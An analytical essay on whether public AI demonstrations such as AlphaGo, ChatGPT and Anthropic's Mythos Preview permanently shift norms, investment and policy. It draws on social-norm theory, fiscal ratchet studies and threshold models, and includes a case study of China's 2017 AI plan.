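# Do public demonstrations of AI capabilities irreversibly shift norms and expectations?

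## What would count as an irreversible shift?

A public demonstration of an AI capability is an event that lets people outside the company that built a system see, or credibly learn, what it can do. Commentators credit a few of these events with permanently changing how much investors spend on AI, how governments treat it and how researchers publish.

There are four main cases. AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind that plays the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie of China, in May 2017. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing system, in February 2019 and, citing worries about misuse, released it in increasingly large versions until November. ChatGPT, which OpenAI put online on 30 November 2022, let anyone with a browser chat with a much stronger system of the same family. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos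 Preview on 7 April 2026 but held the model back from general sale because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

All of these except AlphaGo are language models or products built on one. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes by making a prediction, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. They can also connect it to other software that runs some of what it writes as commands, which is how a language model can attack a computer. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. One of the flaws, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

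Developers look for abilities like this with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for example in cyberattacks, biology or automated AI research. In CyberGym, a benchmark that Anthropic cites for Mythos Preview, a model is given the code of a real program and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. At first only the developer knows the score, and someone then has to decide whether to make it public. That decision is much harder if making it public causes irreversible changes.

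### Demonstrations, papers, releases and briefings

A scientific paper gives specialists a method and data they can check. A demonstration shows a result to people who may not know how the method works. A release lets outsiders use the system or gives them its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with the right hardware can use to run it. A private briefing informs a few selected people, who often don't know who else knows.

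Real events mix these. ChatGPT was both a release and a demonstration. In April 2026 Anthropic made a public announcement, gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others, published a technical account of some flaws that software maintainers had already fixed, and disclosed that it was in talks with US officials. The policy researcher Paulo Carvão wrote the next day, in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026), that this departed from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. If rivals or regulators then changed course, it takes some work to identify which of these actions led them to do so.

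Demonstrations also aren't neutral presentations of fact, because the presenters usually want something from the audience. In *The Demonstration Society* (2022), the sociologist Claude Rosental treats demonstrations as tools to prove, persuade and promote, and also as a form of social exchange. He compares modern product demos with the machine theatres of the Renaissance and the magic-lantern shows of the nineteenth century. Presenters don't always get what they want, and one of Rosental's chapters is titled "Performances with Limited Power".

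### Norms and expectations

An expectation here is a belief about what AI will be able to do or how other people will respond. A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should too. This definition of a norm comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, and its details matter for whether a shift can be reversed.

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, takes a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R applies in S and prefers to conform to it on two conditions:

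- each of these people believes that enough others conform to R in S (an empirical expectation);
- each believes that enough others expect them to conform, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation).

The preference is conditional, because without the beliefs the same person would rather not conform. This separates social norms from moral rules and from private habits such as brushing one's teeth. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) tests for this by asking whether other people's behavior is a reasonable excuse. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "the other soldiers did it too" does not excuse an atrocity. A laboratory that publishes its code because its peers do is following a social norm, but one that would publish regardless of what its peers did has another motive.

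By this definition, a norm can exist even when nobody follows it. Bicchieri distinguishes the people who would conform if they held the right beliefs from the smaller group who hold those beliefs and do conform. Only the first group has to be large for the norm to exist. So when a practice stops overnight, it may have stopped for either of two reasons that look the same from outside. People may no longer care about the rule even under the old conditions, in which case the norm is gone. Or they may still be willing to follow it but have lost confidence in everyone else, in which case restoring that confidence would bring the practice back.

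Expectations about AI can also change while a norm stays the same. Before March 2016, most Go professionals expected the best humans to stay ahead of machines for years, and soon afterwards hardly any did. But the rule against taking outside advice during a tournament game remained. Players still expected each other to follow it and disapproved of anyone who didn't. If anything, the rule became more important once programs could give superhuman advice.

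### Four kinds of change

"Irreversible" means something different for each of four kinds of change: knowledge that something is possible, money spent, institutions and laws, and habits of conduct.

Knowledge is the hardest to withdraw. A demonstration can be evidence that something is possible, which helps other developers even if it gives them no method, because they can stop worrying that the goal is out of reach. Nobody can make a competitor forget that. (People can find out that a demonstration was faked or oversold, but that corrects an error rather than withdrawing knowledge.) A developer can still withhold the method. For many flaws that still lacked a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. The hash lets the company prove later that it had the details all along, without giving attackers anything to use. Anthropic could not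 take back its disclosure in April that the flaws existed, but it could still choose when to release the details.

Spending is irreversible in the trivial sense that money already spent is gone. Investors can stop spending next quarter, but they can't easily reverse the data centres, chips, trained staff and long contracts they have already paid for.

Legislatures can repeal laws and close agencies, but a law stays in force unless they act. By the time they consider repealing a law or closing an agency, the agency has employees and a budget, and firms have planned around its rules.

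Norms of behavior are less stable than they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites smoking in public as a case where a settled norm collapsed within a few years. It also describes a model by Bicchieri and John Duffy in which a society cycles between honest and corrupt norms without settling on either. A norm that can change quickly may also be able to change back.

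Apart from knowledge, then, very little here is strictly irreversible. A more useful notion is the ratchet, a change that persists after its cause fades and is harder to undo than it was to make.

### Four tests

Whether a demonstration produced a ratchet comes down to four questions, which apply to every case:

1. Did the trend change at the date of the demonstration?
2. Was the change new, as opposed to already under way?
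3. Did it last after public attention faded?
4. Did it survive an attempt to undo it?

The first pair concerns cause, in particular what would have happened without the demonstration, and the second concerns permanence. A change can easily pass one pair and fail the other. Spending that jumps the week after a product launch and falls back two years later had a clear cause but did not last. A law that has stood for a decade might have passed even without the event that its sponsors mentioned in their speeches.

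People tend to skip the last question. If nobody has tried to repeal a rule, its survival is weak evidence that repeal would be difficult. For recent events, there has been little time to try. Six months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic moved its partners into a broader programme with three tiers of access, to which qualifying security professionals could apply. So the launch's restriction to a short list of invited users was already loosening by October 2026.

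### The ratchet in public spending

The best-developed version of this problem is in economic history, where scholars have argued for more than sixty years about whether wars and depressions make governments permanently bigger.

In *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) observed that British government spending peaked during the two world wars and settled at a higher level after each. They attributed this to changes in the taxes voters would tolerate. In quiet times, people have fairly stable ideas about a tolerable tax burden, which hold spending down even when the same people would like more services. A war makes much higher taxes acceptable, and they remain acceptable after it ends, so the government can pay for things it had wanted to do before. The war also leaves new obligations, such as pensions for veterans. Peacock and Wiseman called the result a displacement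 effect.

The economic historian Robert Higgs, in an article on the website of the Independent Institute, made the pattern more precise for the United States. In his scheme a ratchet has to meet four conditions. Government grows suddenly in the crisis. It then really does shrink. It nevertheless ends up above the level that its pre-crisis growth would have reached by that date, and it stays above that path indefinitely. If G is the logarithm of the size of government, g its growth rate before the crisis, t₁ the start of the crisis and t₄ the end of the cutbacks, the last two conditions amount to

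G(t) > G(t₁) + g·(t − t₁) for every t from t₄ onward, at least until another crisis comes.

Whether a shift appears to last can depend on the baseline. Suppose spending stands at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year. A war doubles it, and ten years after the outbreak cutbacks have brought it down to 130. Spending is then 30 per cent above its pre-war level but below the 134 it would have reached without the war, so there is no ratchet.

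The test of attempted reversal comes from Higgs's second condition, because without a genuine retrenchment we can't tell whether the change would have reversed. He attributed resistance to reversal partly to agencies and legal precedents, but more to the people who had lived through a crisis and come out with different beliefs about what government could and should do. A counterfactual baseline is always partly a judgement. Higgs recognised that the old trend might have faded without the crisis, in which case his baseline, which extends that trend in a straight line, understates the crisis's effect.

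Critics disputed that point. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), observed that many Western countries were well on the way to larger government before 1914, and that Sweden stayed out of both world wars, had a fairly mild depression and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) reports that government spending in 1980 was 60 per cent of GDP in Sweden and 43 per cent in Britain, which had fought both wars. By 2006 the Swedish share had fallen to 54.3 per cent, so even a very large state can shrink relative to its economy.

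Later statistical work is divided. *Persistence in Government Spending Fluctuations* (Goff, 1998) found that temporary shocks to US government spending persist strongly, as Peacock and Wiseman would predict. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) found that in rich countries from 1975 to 1998, the share of spending in GDP rose in recessions and only partly came down in expansions. *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis* (Henry and Olekalns, 2010) found four trend breaks in British data going back to 1836, two of which coincided with major upheavals. This gives the hypothesis some support, but also indicates that trends break for other reasons.

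The ratchet effect looks weaker in broader samples. Durevall and Henrekson studied about two centuries of Swedish and British data. They found some asymmetry in Britain, mainly after 1948, but concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, looked at 70 countries between 1966 and 2010 and found that the effects of crises on the size and scope of government were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Some researchers still defend the hypothesis, including Novak (2025) in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, but the evidence for it as a general law is weak.

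The evidence for particular episodes is much stronger. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016), in *Political Economy of Redistribution in the United States*, found a substantial upward ratchet in American taxes and transfers due to the Second World War. They propose that the war raised the accepted tax burden and improved the machinery for collecting taxes, and that when defence spending fell, ordinary voters were in a stronger position to claim the revenue. Yet *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US* reports no such ratchet around the First World War. One explanation it offers is that the Great Depression changed norms of social justice between the wars, so the public was ready to keep the increases after the second.

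The same country thus went through two enormous shocks of the same kind, but only one left a ratchet in these programmes. Unlike a world war, which makes a government spend, a Go match or a product launch doesn't force anyone to act. There is therefore even less reason to presume that a demonstration has a permanent effect, and each one needs its own evidence.

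## How could one demonstration change what many people expect and do?

A demonstration can change behavior by changing people's beliefs or by drawing them into commitments that are hard to leave. Economists and sociologists have described five mechanisms that could do this. Several can operate at once, but their effects should last for different lengths of time, and different events would undo them.

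### Evidence that something is possible

A successful demonstration shows other developers that a goal is within reach. Suppose a project costs 10 and pays 100 if the technology turns out to be feasible, and nothing otherwise. A company that puts the chance of feasibility at 5 per cent expects to get back 5 on average, a loss of 5. Then a rival succeeds. The company still doesn't know the rival's method, so it raises its estimate to only 50 per cent, but it now expects to get back 50, a gain of 40.

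The company breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of success, so the rival's result changes the decision only at companies whose estimates it raises from below 10 per cent to above it. A company that already believed in a 20 per cent chance would have invested anyway. The specialists closest to a field may therefore react least, while outsiders who had dismissed the idea change course.

The new belief should last, but the company may not keep investing. If it later decides that a working product would bring in only 15, it expects 7.5 back from an outlay of 10 and should not invest, even though it is as sure as before that the technology can work. The rival's success may lower the payoff if the rival takes most of the customers. An existence proof can therefore change expectations permanently but spending only temporarily. It may also matter less in the long run than it seems, because if another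 laboratory would have shown the same thing a year later, the demonstration brought the knowledge forward by only a year.

### Common knowledge

Many people want to act only if others act too. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, gives the example of a protest that is safe to join only if it is large. In a situation like this, each person has to know that the others have also heard the news, that the others know everyone else has heard it, and so on. A fact that meets this condition is common knowledge. Chwe credits the philosopher David Lewis with first making this argument explicitly, in 1969.

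Chwe illustrates this with two colleagues on a packed bus, one near the front door and the other near the back. A friend on the pavement shouts, inviting them both for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other comes. Suppose both hear the shout. If the one at the back can't tell whether her colleague heard it, she stays on. If she sees him look up but isn't sure he has seen her, she still stays on, because he may think she missed the shout and stay on himself. So they miss the drink even though both heard the invitation.

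An official in a science ministry may believe a technical paper that every expert has read and still hesitate to propose an expensive programme, because she can't be sure that the finance minister, the newspapers or the other parties have understood the paper's importance. A match on national television can change what she does even if it teaches her nothing about the technology, because she and the others all know that the rest of them watched it.

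Chwe's evidence comes partly from advertising. Popular television shows can charge advertisers more per viewer than less popular ones, and the premium is one that companies are willing to pay when they sell products people want more if others want them too. This support is indirect, since advertisers may have other reasons to value a large audience. Chwe also considers the objection that nobody reasons through layers of "she knows that he knows". The official doesn't have to, because it is obvious to her that a televised match is public.

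Common knowledge should make a change fast, but not necessarily permanent. When people want to do what others do, everyone joining and everyone staying away can both be stable outcomes. Once people have moved together, the change tends to hold because nobody wants to move back alone. But an equally public failure could move them all back just as quickly.

### Threshold cascades

People also react to what others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one will join if 1 other person is rioting, one if 2 are, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 were replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first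 person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

The two crowds differ by one person, so the size of a reaction is a poor guide to how many people an event persuaded. In *Threshold Models Revised*, Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed.

In Granovetter's notation, r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

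r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process settles at a point where F(r) = r.

Suppose that 10 per cent of firms always invest in AI, 10 per cent never do, and the other 80 per cent invest only if at least 40 per cent of firms already do. Then 10 per cent of firms will invest if fewer than 40 per cent already do, and 90 per cent will invest otherwise. Investment can therefore stay at either 10 or 90 per cent. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied similar models in the same decade, also had as his main finding that more than one equilibrium is possible.

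If 10 per cent of firms are already investing and a demonstration briefly persuades another 35 per cent to invest, the share rises to 45 per cent. This is above the threshold for the remaining conditional firms, so they invest too and the share reaches 90 per cent. When the excitement fades, the 35 per cent have a new reason to continue, because nearly everyone else is investing. If the demonstration had persuaded only 20 per cent, the share would have reached 30 per cent, nobody else would have joined, and it would have fallen back to 10 per cent. The persuasion also has to last long enough for the other firms to notice and respond.

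In this example the change is harder to undo than it was to make. It took a push of 30 percentage points to reach the threshold, but more than 50 points' worth of firms would have to pull out together to get back below it. That asymmetry comes from the numbers. If the threshold were 60 per cent, it would take 50 points to start the cascade and only a little over 30 to reverse it. A cascade can therefore outlast its cause without being a ratchet. (Granovetter's simplest version leaves out the possibility that people quit after joining, so the example adds the assumption that firms keep reconsidering.)

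*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such tipping points exist among real people. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly chosen members of a group looked at a picture of a face and each entered a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name.

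In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, a majority of the other players adopted the new name every time. In one matched pair of groups, the new name failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate. The researchers had predicted a tipping point from a model in which people choose a name based on what they remember of recent rounds. In that model, longer memories make a convention harder to overturn, and the researchers did not expect the threshold to be 25 per cent everywhere.

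The failed groups behaved like the firms in the example that fall back to 10 per cent. A demonstration is temporary, but the confederates kept using the new name until the end, so the experiment did not test whether it would have lasted after they left. The incentives suggest that it would have, since a player who went back to the old name alone would have lost money. Companies' incentives are less simple, because they care about whether the investment pays as well as what their competitors do.

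### Sunk costs and increasing returns

Money that a company can't get back should not affect its next decision, so a company can have good reason to continue a project after it stops believing what led it to start. Suppose the company in the earlier example has already spent 8 of the 10 that its project costs when new evidence lowers its estimate of feasibility back to 5 per cent. Finishing costs 2 more and brings in 5 on average, so the company should finish the project, even though it would not have started it at those odds.

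This effect lasts about as long as the asset does. When the chips in a data centre wear out or become obsolete, the owner has to decide whether to pay full price for new ones, and the money spent on the old ones is irrelevant to that decision.

Increasing returns can last much longer. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more worth using as more people use them. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, lists Arthur's four sources of this effect:

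- other technologies that fit the leading one and make it more useful;
- economies of scale that build up over time;
- users who get better at it with practice;
- network effects, where each new user makes it more valuable to the rest.

Joly adds that approaches nobody supports early on can stop being viable. In his example, the commitment to genetically modified crops in agricultural research has shut out ecological farming methods that might also bring large benefits. The political scientist Paul Pierson extended Arthur's argument to politics, where people organise their lives around existing rules and designers often make institutions hard to change on purpose.

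Of the five mechanisms, increasing returns give the strongest reason to expect a lasting change, but mainly in which approach to AI prevails. A demonstration that makes investors favour one approach over its competitors could have very long-lasting effects if it comes while the approaches are still roughly level, but might have almost none once one approach dominates. Because increasing returns magnify small advantages of every kind, it is hard to show afterwards that the demonstration decided the outcome, rather than a cheap component, a gifted student or a well-timed grant.

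### Promises that turn into obligations

In *Promising Technology* (1993), the sociologist Harro van Lente argued that expectations about a technology come to bind the people who hold them, because promises turn into requirements. He and Arie Rip later developed this into a general account of how new technologies win support. Someone promises that a technology will do something valuable, and funders, regulators and customers who take the promise seriously turn it into more specific targets. The developers then have to meet those targets to keep their support, and they adjust the promise as results come in. If they fail to deliver something that was optional at the start, they now have to explain why.

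A demonstration can start this process by making a promise credible. Joly argues that a promise also needs legitimacy, which its supporters often get by claiming that action is urgent and that latecomers will be shut out. A minister who announces a national AI plan the month after a famous match will face questions about the plan for years, even after many people have forgotten the match.

Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling at a regular pace, is a well-known example from computing. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* attributes the trend more to collective behavior than to laws of nature. A chip maker that expected its competitors to keep to the schedule had to plan to do the same. But the law also lasted partly because people repeatedly changed what it required to keep it accurate.

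Vague promises can discourage investment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* looks at two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery, where promises were influential in policy debates but too open-ended for companies to know what to build. Companies saw no clear demand and waited for each other to act. By this argument, a demonstration that convinces everyone that AI will transform everything might more easily lead a government to write a strategy than a company to build a factory.

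Obligations can easily outlast excitement, but they need some results. Joly notes that when gene therapy disappointed, researchers and public authorities began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole. A promise that has become a requirement can keep a project going for years, but it can also give funders a reason to end the project if the results fall short.

### The view that attention soon moves on

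A rival view in political science is that most of the response to a dramatic event will be brief. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the existing arrangements. They feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and their attention shifts to another issue. The original problem then gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

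In John Kingdon's theory, a policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together, and it usually closes soon. Advocates can use the window if they have a proposal ready, but they are often too late if they start drafting one when it opens. By this account, two countries could watch the same demonstration and respond quite differently, depending on which plans their officials already had.

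Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events covers sudden, rare and harmful events, such as earthquakes and oil spills, that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Most AI demonstrations fit this description poorly because they harm nobody directly. The announcement of Mythos Preview fits it better than a Go match does, because it revealed that many software systems had dangerous flaws.

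This tradition allows for some lasting change. Downs wrote that the agencies and programmes created at the height of public interest "almost always persist", and that a problem gets more attention after going through the cycle than it did before. So his view conflicts with the idea of a ratchet mainly on public interest, and much less on institutions.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's claims using 2,071 occasions when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body between March 1933 and July 1982. In almost every policy area, this activity clearly peaked in one decade. In the five areas for which they report a comparison, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. They also compared these peaks with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In 11 of 12 areas, government activity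 peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the next one, as we would expect if public attention drives government activity. In social welfare, activity peaked a decade before public concern.

The 66 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The period labelled "1930s" covers less than seven years and the one labelled "1970s" more than twelve. When the counts are divided by the actual number of years, changes in welfare rise clearly, from about 1.0 a year before the peak to 2.0 after it, and changes in defence rise more, from 1.9 to 4.6. But transport falls from 2.2 to 1.8. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s and isn't among the five, falls too. The comparison also doesn't allow for the general growth of the federal government, the baseline problem that Higgs tried to solve for public spending. And the count includes closures, so a high level of activity doesn't necessarily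 mean survival.

Peters and Hogwood are more convincing on what happens to agencies after the initial burst. The government typically replaced them with successors that dealt with similar problems or served similar people. By then, the agencies had clients as well as staff, and clients with real benefits to lose could resist abolition in a way that nobody could when the benefits were hypothetical. Someone who checked only whether an agency still had its original name would often wrongly conclude that the policy had ended.

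### What evidence would separate the two views

Both views predict a burst of activity just after a demonstration, so later behavior is better evidence of which is right. If attention drives the response, people should start fewer new projects and propose fewer new rules as news coverage declines, and most of the projects and rules that last should date from the peak in coverage. If a cascade or increasing returns are sustaining the response, people should keep starting new projects after the coverage ends. Sunk costs would produce an intermediate pattern, in which companies finish the data centres they have begun but don't order more.

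Knowing who changed course also helps distinguish between these explanations. An existence proof should influence people who had doubted that the capability was possible, whereas common knowledge can influence people who never doubted it. If specialists read a technical paper in January but changed their plans only after a televised match in March, publicity probably mattered more to them than information. In a cascade, the firms that join late should be responding to their competitors, and some may never have found the demonstration very impressive.

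A practice may persist for years because people still believe in it, or because each of them is waiting for the others to stop. The economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler explain in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that data on past social changes make it difficult to tell whether a norm still reflects what people want. They therefore ran a large laboratory experiment for *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, in which participants' preferences changed gradually while the pressure to conform remained. Outside the laboratory, the nearest substitute is to ask people privately what they would do if their competitors stopped.

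Downs thought that issues go through his cycle when they are not exciting in themselves, or have stopped being exciting, but AI developers keep producing new demonstrations, which may keep AI exciting. If spending is still high three years after a famous launch, it may have outlasted the attention that the launch attracted, or newer launches may have renewed that attention. To tell which, researchers would need to study a period when public interest in AI fell, or a country or industry that the later demonstrations did not reach.

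## Did AlphaGo set off the AI programmes of China and South Korea?

The governments of South Korea and China both had AI programmes before either of AlphaGo's matches in those countries, although many writers have treated the programmes as reactions to Go. Both governments did make announcements soon after the matches. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, and two days after the last game the South Korean government promised to spend a trillion won on AI, though most of that money wasn't new. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and less than eight weeks later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

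### Two matches, two audiences

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. The game has far too many possible continuations for a computer to check them all. DeepMind therefore trained one neural network to suggest promising moves, at first by imitating human games, and another to estimate which side was winning. AlphaGo used both networks to choose which continuations to explore, and it improved by playing against itself.

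Specialists had some warning, because in January 2016 DeepMind published a paper reporting that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. But Fan was much weaker than Lee. In a memo written while AlphaGo led Lee 2–0, Lynn noted that the top professionals, including Lee himself, had expected an overwhelming human win. According to Quartz, machines were expected as late as 2014 to need another decade to win. Lee won the fourth game, the only one that AlphaGo lost in either match.

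The result in Seoul was therefore news even to experts, and DeepMind says more than 200 million people watched worldwide. A Korean newspaper's Go correspondent described a gloomy evening on which many people drank, a remark that South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeated the following year. Because the information and the publicity arrived together, it is impossible to tell from the Korean reaction which mattered more.

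The Wuzhen match was less public in its host country. The Chinese government banned outlets from covering it live. Ding (2018) suggests in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that this was perhaps because officials worried about national pride. Officials could still follow the games, but most of the public couldn't watch together, so a shared national spectacle is unlikely to explain what the government did next. The result can't have been much of a surprise either, since Ke had written before the first game that the future belonged to AI.

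### The evidence that Go changed minds in Beijing

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists who translate Chinese technology policy, gives these targets:

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
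| 2025 | Reach a world-leading level in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Ding compares these targets with a market researcher's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. By that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the first target.

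Most of the evidence that Go lay behind the plan comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI and spoke to The New York Times for its report on the plan. Other writers then repeated their account in stronger or weaker forms. Quartz wrote that the Go defeats played a role in China's ambitions. In Ding's version, the professors called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that startled the United States in 1957, and officials immediately reconsidered their AI strategy. According to an article carried by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, the matches galvanised politicians to invest, and the two professors helped shape the plan. All three versions rest on the same interviews, so they are not independent evidence. The professors were in a good position to know whether Go influenced the plan, but as advisers to a large spending programme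 they also had reasons to describe the need for it as sudden and urgent.

The other well-known witness is Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China. In a passage published by the Asia Society, he describes looking out over Zhongguancun, the city's technology district, during the Ke Jie match. He writes that people there took AlphaGo's victories as a challenge and an inspiration, and that the victories became China's Sputnik moment. Lee knew the technology industry there well, but his passage is mainly about entrepreneurs and investors, and his own fund stood to gain from their excitement.

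Some better evidence comes from 2016, before there was a plan whose origins needed explaining. Ding reports that in April of that year, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission took part in a workshop on what the Lee Sedol match meant for military command and decision-making. He also cites Wuzhen Institute data showing that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, had their largest spike of 2016 right after AlphaGo's victory. So the match got the attention of the public and of at least some of the military. It is harder to establish whether it also changed what the civilian government did.

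### What China had already planned

The order of events matters here. The dates below come mainly from Ding and from a policy timeline by South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute in *국내외 AI 정책 방향과 시사점* (공, 2017).

- **2015:** China launches Made in China 2025, which stresses home-grown innovation in manufacturing, and Internet Plus, a digital initiative closely tied to AI.
- **March 2016:** Lee Sedol loses in Seoul.
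- **April 2016:** Three ministries and agencies publish a robotics plan for 2016–2020.
- **May 2016:** Four agencies publish a three-year plan for AI under Internet Plus, with the goal of a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan.
- **July 2016:** The government announces 15 science and technology "megaprojects". AI isn't among them.
- **October 2016:** The Obama administration publishes the first of its reports on AI.
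- **February 2017:** AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject, and the state agrees to fund a deep-learning laboratory led by Baidu.
- **May 2017:** Ke Jie loses in Wuzhen.
- **July 2017:** The State Council completes its plan on the 8th and releases it on the 20th.

The plans of April and May 2016 came out so soon after the Seoul match that officials had probably drafted much of them beforehand. The armed forces had started even earlier. According to Ding, they increased investment in AI in response to the "Third Offset", a strategy that the US Department of Defense announced in 2014.

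China's megaprojects are the strongest evidence against the view that AlphaGo caused a sudden change. Four months after Lee's defeat, the Chinese government chose these 15 technological priorities for the period to 2030 and left out AI, which it added only seven months later. The omission is hard to reconcile with an immediate change of strategy, though it doesn't prove that no senior officials cared about AlphaGo, because a list like this takes a long time to negotiate.

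The Ke Jie match came too late to have had much effect. By then AI was a megaproject and had appeared for the first time in the premier's annual report to the legislature, and the State Council finished its AI plan six weeks after Ke's last game. The following year, the South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* said that this defeat had spurred China into a state-directed effort to catch up, but most of that effort was already under way.

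American policy is a serious rival explanation for the plan. Ding notes that searches on Baidu also jumped in October 2016, when the first of the Obama administration's reports came out, and that some analysts saw similarities between the reports and the plan. The plan's opening section fits this explanation, as it describes AI as a new focus of international competition, notes that the major developed countries are issuing their own strategies, and then discusses slowing growth and an ageing population. It doesn't mention Go, but this omission is only weak evidence against AlphaGo's influence, because a cabinet document might well leave out a board game that had embarrassed the country. Ding also warns here of "mirror-imaging", which means assuming that others react to events as one would oneself.

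Chinese experts also saw their country as a follower. In a book that Ding translates, scholars from the technology company Tencent and a government research institute wrote that China had released its national AI strategy after the United States and Canada. Those two governments wrote strategies even though AlphaGo had not beaten a Go champion from either country, so China would probably have written one without AlphaGo too.

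Politics inside the Chinese government explains some of the plan's contents. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) offers three readings by members of the DigiChina team, none of which relies on Go to explain why the plan appeared. Rogier Creemers calls the plan a legacy of central planning rather than a moonshot, because it has a long wish list instead of one clear objective, and some phrases are there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster point to the role of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been losing influence and gained a new office to promote the plan. Elsa Kania takes the plan's content more seriously, citing its detailed agenda and significant funding, and thinks that China might eventually overtake the United States.

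The Sputnik comparison also suited many people, including investors and officials. Meng (2023) draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, and argues that international capital and the Chinese developmental state talk about AI in increasingly similar ways, while the actual politics varies with the place and the people involved. A story about a nation shocked into action is useful to an investor raising a fund and to a ministry defending a budget, which may help explain why the comparison spread so widely when so few witnesses had attested to it.

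Chinese companies had also moved before the government. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) describes technology giants investing heavily well before any official targets. According to Ding, more AI companies started up in China in 2014–2016, and raised more money, than in all the years before. Newsweek (2019) reports that China's share of global AI venture funding reached 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of the United States for the first time. It presents this, and $4.5 billion of private investment over five years, as part of a rush of money after the Ke Jie match. But those five years ended in 2017, so more than half of them had passed before AlphaGo played Lee.

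Private investment also fell from its peak. Stanford University's annual *AI Index* put it at about $17 billion in 2021, $13 billion in 2022 and $8 billion in 2023, before it recovered slightly in 2024. Those years also brought a crackdown on Chinese technology companies, American restrictions on chip exports and a weak economy, so we can infer little from the fall about how long an effect of AlphaGo might have lasted. It does show that private investors could pull back. The state's commitment was steadier, with targets running to 2030. But DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, a later summary by the same translators, suggests that even the people who wrote the plan might call those targets educated guesses.

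China's results on the four tests are mixed. Public interest jumped at the time of the Seoul match, but the government was already developing its AI policy and did not sharply change course. The state programme lasted, but no Chinese leader has tried to cancel it, so we don't know how hard that would be. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Lee's defeat made AI more urgent for officials who were already working on it, and so perhaps brought the plan forward or made it more ambitious.

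### How the plan alarmed Americans

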